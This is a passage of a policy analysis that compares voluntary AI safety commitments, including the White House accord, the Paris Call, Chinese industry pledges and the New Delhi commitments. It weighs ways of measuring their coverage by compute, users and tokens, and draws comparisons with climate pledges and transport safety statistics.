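On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

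- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

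All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord does not increase the number of developers covered by voluntary commitments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had also already adopted several of the practices. The accord's main addition is an outside auditor, which the Seoul text did not require.

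The accord had no deadlines until early December. According to Stan, each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

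Earlier pledges to the White House show why outside checks matter. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* criticised the lack of any mechanism for monitoring them. The sixteen companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have signed the new accord. The scores used only public evidence, so a company could have done more than it disclosed. Auditors could find this out, but the public would learn of it only if someone published their findings.

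### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results. A coverage figure for the Paris Call should therefore specify which version of the declaration it uses and the date of that version.

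Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) are Seoul signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in one respect. Frontier developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage that public measures of AI use mostly miss. They also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. But they agreed to no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told reporters that the declaration lacks teeth. The developers also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which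 adds little to coverage where those standards are already binding.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles and a group of technology companies announced ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles include prudence at the frontier and technology that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Unlike the Seoul text, they concern AI in general, including its effects on work, education and the environment.

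It isn't clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to contributors, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation, a British charity, facilitated the talks. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes them as confidential and says they also involved government and academia. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the companies signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

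The coverage formula needs a yes or no for each developer, and a list of attendees doesn't establish whether a developer committed to the principles. It would be safer to leave the principles out. Doing so removes no company from the count at present, because all six companies that the Ditchley Foundation names have signed the Seoul commitments.

### China's own commitments

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu among the seventeen companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The state-backed China AI Industry Alliance organised the pledge. AI Frontiers also lists Tencent as a signatory, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* adds Huawei. None of these six companies is on the Seoul list. Five more companies signed an updated version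 of the Chinese pledge in July 2025.

The Chinese signatories promised to assess the safety of models and services before release and to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, including by red teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and checking alignment. The 2025 update added a promise to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which could refer to catastrophic misuse. The testing pledge is in one sense broader than the Seoul commitments because it covers models and services generally. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models would therefore count regardless of where the frontier is drawn.

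It is harder to judge how similar the two promises are. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese text closely mirrors Seoul's. AGORA's summary of the Chinese text lists safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research, but no counterpart to the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds and stop if a model cannot stay below them. A company could run every test on the Chinese list and release the model whatever the results. Outsiders also have less to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities but has not disclosed the evaluations.

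### Three regimes compared

The table uses the same denominators for the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Chinese commitments. For the Chinese commitments, the lower figures count only the six companies named above, and the upper figures allow for signatories whose names are unconfirmed.

| Measure | Seoul (20 companies) | White House (6) | Chinese commitments (17, later 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
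| Capability, 3 months | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability, 12 months | 63% | 50% | 25–50% |
| Compute in use | at least 38% | at least 38% | about 5% at most |
| Users of five chatbots | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Tokens worldwide | 46–73% | 46–73% | 27–54% |
| OpenRouter tokens | 29% | 15% | 68–85% |

The Seoul commitments cover at least seven times as much compute as the Chinese commitments, but the Chinese commitments cover more than twice as many tokens on OpenRouter. Which regime covers more AI therefore depends on the denominator.

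The White House accord has less than a third as many signatories as the Seoul commitments but covers the same share of compute in use and of users. The other fourteen Seoul signatories add no measurable coverage on either measure, partly because nobody has good data on Amazon's and Microsoft's own use of compute. On OpenRouter, the Seoul commitments cover 29% and the White House accord covers 15%, and Zhipu and MiniMax account for the whole difference.

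A pledge with more signatories can also cover less. The Paris Call has nine or ten companies, compared with the accord's six. Because Google and Meta are not among them, it covers about 18% of compute, plus whatever Microsoft uses, and 41% of users, compared with 75% for the accord.

### Where voluntary coverage meets the law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet a legal duty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that signatories may use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, while developers that don't sign must demonstrate it another way.

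By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, but the Act still applied to it. Counting the Code's signatories therefore measures how companies have chosen to comply, and using that count to measure legal coverage would wrongly leave Meta out. The Act's duties would also apply to a developer that had joined no voluntary regime if it offered a model with systemic risk in the EU.

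California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to the Seoul promise because large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar requirement. Developers still write their own frameworks, so they choose much of the content.

The largest American developers are now legally required to do part of what they promised at Seoul. On the user measure, this applies to the entire 75%, which consists of OpenAI's and Google's users. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 29 points belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Californian law clearly covers. Another 3 belong to Nvidia, and it is unclear whether the company has trained a model large enough to qualify. The remaining 14 belong to Zhipu and MiniMax, which are probably too small for the law to apply.

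These 14 points are most likely covered by the Seoul promise alone, and neither company has published a framework. Other companies, however, published frameworks before any law required them to. Twelve signatories had done so by March 2025, six months before California's governor signed SB 53. The EU's Act already existed by then, so these frameworks can't be attributed entirely to the commitments.

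Since 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to register models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. DeepSeek and ByteDance are thus also subject to mandatory testing, though mainly for content and security rather than catastrophic risk. This further complicates the comparison, because whether their AI counts as "covered by law" depends on which duty the analyst has in mind.

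### Counting each developer once

Adding the coverage of several regimes can produce nonsense. Seoul and the White House accord each cover 75% of users, but together they still cover 75%, because the users are the same people. For any two regimes,

combined coverage = coverage of A + coverage of B − coverage of both

None of the six confirmed Chinese signatories also signed the Seoul commitments, so the combined figure in OpenRouter's top ten is 29% + 68%, or 97%. If Zhipu turned out to have signed the Chinese commitments as well, both figures would include its 11%, and the analyst would have to subtract it once.

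Different names can cause the same mistake. Duball calls the White House accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so someone compiling a list of pledges from news reports could enter it twice. They could also double-count xAI and SpaceX, or Google and Google DeepMind.

The simplest way to include the law is to group each developer by the strictest duty that applies to it. The table does this for OpenRouter's top ten, using California's requirement to publish a framework as the legal duty.

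| Status | Developers | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty and Seoul pledge | Anthropic, OpenAI | 12% |
| Seoul pledge, legal duty uncertain | Nvidia | 3% |
| Seoul pledge, probably no legal duty | Zhipu, MiniMax | 14% |
| Chinese pledge only | DeepSeek, Tencent | 68% |
| No confirmed pledge | Moonshot | 3% |

The shares add up to 100%, and a later pledge by OpenAI or Anthropic would not change them. A headline of "97% covered" would be accurate based on this table, but more than two-thirds of that 97% would come from a pledge with no known commitment to stop.

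## Tests for choosing a measure, with examples from climate and transport

Depending on the measure, the Seoul commitments cover anywhere from 29% of AI to all of it. Someone choosing between these figures can ask four things about a measure:

- Does it track the harm that the regime exists to prevent?
- Can outsiders measure it?
- Can a company or government inflate it without reducing risk?
- Does a figure from this year mean the same as one from last year?

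The table applies these tests to the five measures. The harm is severe risk, as in the Seoul text.

| Measure | Tracks severe harm | Outsiders can measure it | Hard to inflate | Comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Fair: shows who meets new dangers first, ignores amount of use | Good for released models | Fair: developers can tune models to public tests | Fair, within one version of an index |
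| Training compute | Fair as a filter, poor as a sum | Poor for recent models, fair for whole companies | Poor per model, fair per company | Fair: the unit is fixed, but a FLOP buys more capability each year |
| Users | Poor | Fair: companies choose their own definitions | Poor | Fair, if the definition stays the same |
| Inference tokens | Poor | Good on one marketplace, poor worldwide | Poor | Poor: requests keep getting longer |
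| Risk-weighted use | Good by definition | Poor | Poor: the result follows from the assumptions | Poor: each new model changes the estimates |

The ratings for harm would change with the regime, but the other three columns would stay much the same.

It is hard to find a denominator that both tracks harm and can be measured. Risk-weighted use would track harm, but nobody can calculate it. OpenRouter's token counts are precise to the hundredth of a trillion but have little to do with the risk of a pandemic.

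Comparability over time is easier to repair. Write *v* for a developer's share of the total and *s* for whether it has signed, with 0 marking the earlier date and 1 the later. Then

change in coverage = Σ v₀(s₁ − s₀) + Σ s₁(v₁ − v₀)

The left-hand sum is the change in coverage from companies signing or withdrawing, and the right-hand sum is the change from some companies growing faster than others. Coverage of OpenRouter's leading models fell from 100% to 29% in the year to December 2026. No company in the earlier ranking had withdrawn, so the left-hand sum is zero and all 71 points of the fall came from traffic moving to other developers. A government that saw only the total might conclude that companies were abandoning their commitments.

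### Why emissions work for climate

Climate policy has the same problem of deciding what a pledge covers, but it has a much better denominator. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, and other greenhouse gases convert into carbon dioxide at agreed rates. (The rates involve some judgment, since methane counts for more over 20 years than over 100.)

The coverage formula shows why this matters. If *q* is the quantity each party emits and *h* is the harm per unit, coverage weighted by harm is

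Σ(h·q·s) / Σ(h·q)

When *h* is the same for everyone, it cancels, leaving Σ(q·s) / Σq, which is the share of emissions covered. We can then calculate what share of the harm a pledge covers without estimating the harm per tonne. With AI, nobody knows the value of *h*, and it doesn't cancel because it varies enormously between tokens, depending on who is asking, which model answers and whether its safeguards hold.

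Warming also grows roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions, so a regime that eliminated half of future emissions would prevent about half of future warming. But a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if a regime covered every other developer.

Climate analysts publish several figures even when they have a good denominator. The Net Zero Tracker, a project of Oxford Net Zero and three other research groups, records which governments and companies have promised to reach net-zero emissions. The table lists its results alongside the World Bank's figure for carbon pricing, which makes emitters pay for each tonne they emit.

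| What counts as covered | Denominator | Coverage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a net zero target | Countries | 69% (137 of 198) | November 2026 |
| The same | Emissions | at least 76% | November 2026 |
| The same | Emissions | 74% | September 2025 |
| The same | GDP | 77% | September 2025 |
| The same | Population | 79% | September 2025 |
| Only strong commitments with clear plans | Emissions | 5% | 2021 |
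| Emissions subject to a carbon price | Emissions | just over 29% | May 2026 |

The November 2026 figures come from Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026). For the previous year, *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares of world population, output and emissions covered by the same list of countries, so only the weights differ. China and India both have targets, which raises the population share. The United States abandoned its target in 2025, which lowers the output and emissions shares more than the population share, because it has a much larger share of the world's output and emissions than of its people.

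The American exit changed the order of the three measures. A year earlier, coverage had been 93% by GDP, 88% by population and 87% by emissions. Coverage by GDP then fell 16 points, dropping below coverage by population, which fell 9 points. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so roughly half of the fall in population coverage must have other causes. One may be that the tracker had begun to reclassify countries whose only evidence of a target was membership of an alliance formed in 2019, which can lower measured coverage even if no country changes its policy.

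Straub and colleagues also note that counting the 19 American states with their own targets would raise GDP coverage to 83%. The AI equivalent would be a company that has not signed a commitment but owns a laboratory that has.

Counting these pledges is a generous test of membership, because they include targets that governments have only proposed. When the tracker launched in 2021, pledges covered 77% of emissions, but strong commitments with clear plans covered only 5%, according to *80% of world economy now aiming for net zero* (2021). The publication test for the Seoul commitments lowers coverage far less, from 63% to 50% on the 12-month capability measure, largely because any published framework passes.

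Carbon pricing coverage can be measured by GDP or by emissions, much as the coverage of AI commitments can be measured by developers or by models. The World Bank's 2025 study found that carbon pricing covers two-thirds of global GDP, according to Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP*, but just over a quarter of emissions, according to the World Bank's *Global Carbon Pricing Mobilizes Over $100 Billion for Public Budgets* (2025). The figures probably differ because the GDP figure counts the whole economy of any place with a carbon price, while the emissions figure leaves out the farms, cars and factories that don't pay it. "Two-thirds of AI companies have signed" could mislead in the same way if most of what those companies run is outside the commitments.

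Another advantage of a carbon price is that its strictness can be measured in dollars per tonne. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) gives an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. If that average is weighted by emissions, 29% coverage at $21 amounts to about $6 a tonne across all the world's emissions, a figure that would rise if either coverage or the price did. AI developers' risk thresholds have no common scale, so no similar calculation can show whether wide coverage by lax frameworks is better than narrow coverage by strict ones.

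### Deaths per kilometre, hour or journey

Transport safety has no standard unit like the tonne of emissions used in climate policy. Statisticians divide deaths by distance, time or number of trips, and whether flying looks safer than driving depends on which they choose.

| Deaths per billion | Journeys | Hours | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, Britain, 1990–2000 | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |
| Car, Britain, 1990–2000 | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
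| Air, EU, mid-1990s | | 365 | 0.8 |
| Car, EU, mid-1990s | | 300 | 8 |

In the British figures, flying is about 60 times safer than driving per kilometre and four times safer per hour, but almost three times as deadly per journey. The European Transport Safety Council's *Crash Risks in EU Transport* (1999) found flying ten times safer per kilometre but slightly more dangerous per hour. The hourly result is fragile, because the council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) more than halved the hourly estimate for air travel, to 160.

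The rates are linked by simple multiplication:

deaths per journey = deaths per kilometre × kilometres per journey

The British data imply that the average flight was about 2,340 kilometres long and the average car trip about 13. The journey column therefore compares a flight from London to Athens with a short local drive. This makes it useless to someone deciding how to get to Athens, though it does show how likely a person is to die on the trip they are about to take.

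Distance is a suitable denominator for a traveller with a fixed destination, but it also favours airlines. *Flying is by far the safest form of transport*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses American figures of 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles for flying and 7.3 for cars. In the 1999 European figures, however, 82% of crashes happened during take-off, approach and landing, so a short flight has nearly as much risk as a long one over far fewer kilometres. In 2003, the council calculated that high-speed trains were safer than planes for trips under 600 kilometres, even though the two were about equal per kilometre on average.

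Researchers who want to know whether aviation is getting safer have reason to count deaths per boarding rather than per kilometre, because longer routes would lower the rate per kilometre even if no take-off became safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977, as reported in Fortune (2025).

Each denominator thus measures something different, and the same is true for AI. Counting users measures how many people a promise reaches, and counting tokens measures how much of the work it reaches. Counting only developers in a narrow capability band shows whether those likely to meet a new danger first have made the promise. Users relate to tokens as journeys relate to kilometres, since a developer's tokens are its users multiplied by tokens per user. A company whose customers run agents all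 day has a larger share of tokens than of users, just as a long-haul airline has a larger share of kilometres than of journeys.

All three transport rates start from the same deaths, which officials can count. The analogy is limited because the severe harms that the Seoul commitments address have mostly not happened, so there is no agreed number to divide.

### Ways to inflate a figure

Few people publish coverage figures for AI, so companies have little reason to manipulate them yet. But companies already have reasons to manipulate the inputs to those figures, because investors like large user numbers and a model below a compute threshold avoids legal duties.

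Tokens are the easiest measure to inflate, because a company can give them away. If a Seoul signatory offered a free model on OpenRouter that attracted 50 trillion new tokens a week, coverage of the top ten would rise from 29% to about 47%, even though DeepSeek would still process as many tokens as before and nobody would be safer. A signatory could also raise coverage by setting a coding agent to take more steps and reread its record more often by default. Weighting by spending would exclude the free model's tokens but not the agent's extra tokens, because customers pay for those.

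User counts grow when a company puts a chatbot inside a product people already use. If Google reported the 2 billion people who saw AI summaries in its search results instead of the Gemini app's 1 billion users, coverage across the five chatbots would rise from 75% to 82% without any change in what people did. If ByteDance then added Doubao to a popular video app and claimed a billion users, coverage would fall to 71%. Counting only people who typed or spoke a request to the assistant would remove most of this effect, but companies would have to report that number.

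Developers can game training compute in the opposite direction, because they usually want to look small. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could instead train three specialised models with 4 × 10^25 each, all below California's threshold of 10^26. Or it could train one large model, keep it private, and distil it into a released model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If non-signatories did this, their models would drop out of the denominator and coverage would rise. Signatories had 30 of the 33 models above the EU's threshold in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so coverage would have been 100% if the other three had been slightly smaller.

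If the measure adds up all of a company's compute, the company can't lower its total by splitting one large training run into three small ones or by distilling from a model it keeps private. The measure fails only when the company distills a model that belongs to someone else.

Tuning models to public tests raises their capability scores. Whoever supplies the risk estimates can skew risk-weighted coverage. This measure is also subject to the mitigation paradox if the estimates are for the risk that remains after safeguards.

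Governments can also use a method simpler than any of these, calculating several figures and announcing the highest. The British government could truthfully say today that the Seoul commitments cover 100% of developers within three months of the frontier, without mentioning that the figure within twelve months is 63%. Fixing the denominator and the cut-off before seeing the results would prevent this. So would publishing several measures together every time, as the Net Zero Tracker did in 2025.

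Even with a good denominator, a coverage figure does not show whether commitments have weakened. Net Zero Tracker examined the 50 largest listed companies in 2026 and found that more had weakened or dropped emissions targets than had strengthened them. Some narrowed the emissions a target applied to or recast a commitment as an aspiration. A company can do this and keep its net zero target, so it still counts as covered. The AI developers that have weakened their pledges to pause also still count as covered, because they all remain Seoul signatories with published frameworks.

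### What companies have promised to disclose

Several of these problems would shrink if developers published more about how people use their models. Some have pledged to publish statistics based on anonymised and aggregated usage data, as part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at an AI summit in February 2026 (Kumar, 2026).

IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian participants and describes the others as "global frontier AI firms". That description is too vague for calculating coverage because it doesn't establish whether ByteDance or DeepSeek, whose usage data would add most to what outsiders know, has promised anything.

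The pledge also has a different purpose from the Seoul commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how the summits' focus shifted from existential risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the practical effects of AI in New Delhi. India's technology ministry wants the data as evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company could meet that aim by reporting only percentages, such as the share of use that came from teachers or programmers, without disclosing total use.

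| Missing figure | Measure it would improve | Would the New Delhi pledge supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use by task or sector | Risk-weighted use | Probably, though sorted by occupation and not by danger |
| Total tokens, with input and output separate | Inference tokens | Only if companies publish totals |
| Monthly users on a common definition | Users | Only if companies agree on one |
| Share of use that goes to frontier models | Users and tokens | Possibly |
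| Compute for research and training | Training compute | No, because it isn't usage |
| Use inside the company | Risk-weighted use | Unclear |

Since the summit, Anthropic has published two editions of its Economic Index, and OpenAI has extended its data on ChatGPT use to September 2026. The pledge describes this kind of publication, but both companies had published such data before February, so they might well have continued without the pledge.

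If each participating company's report also included its total monthly tokens, split into new input, cached input and output, an analyst could convert the report's percentages into token counts and compare them across companies.
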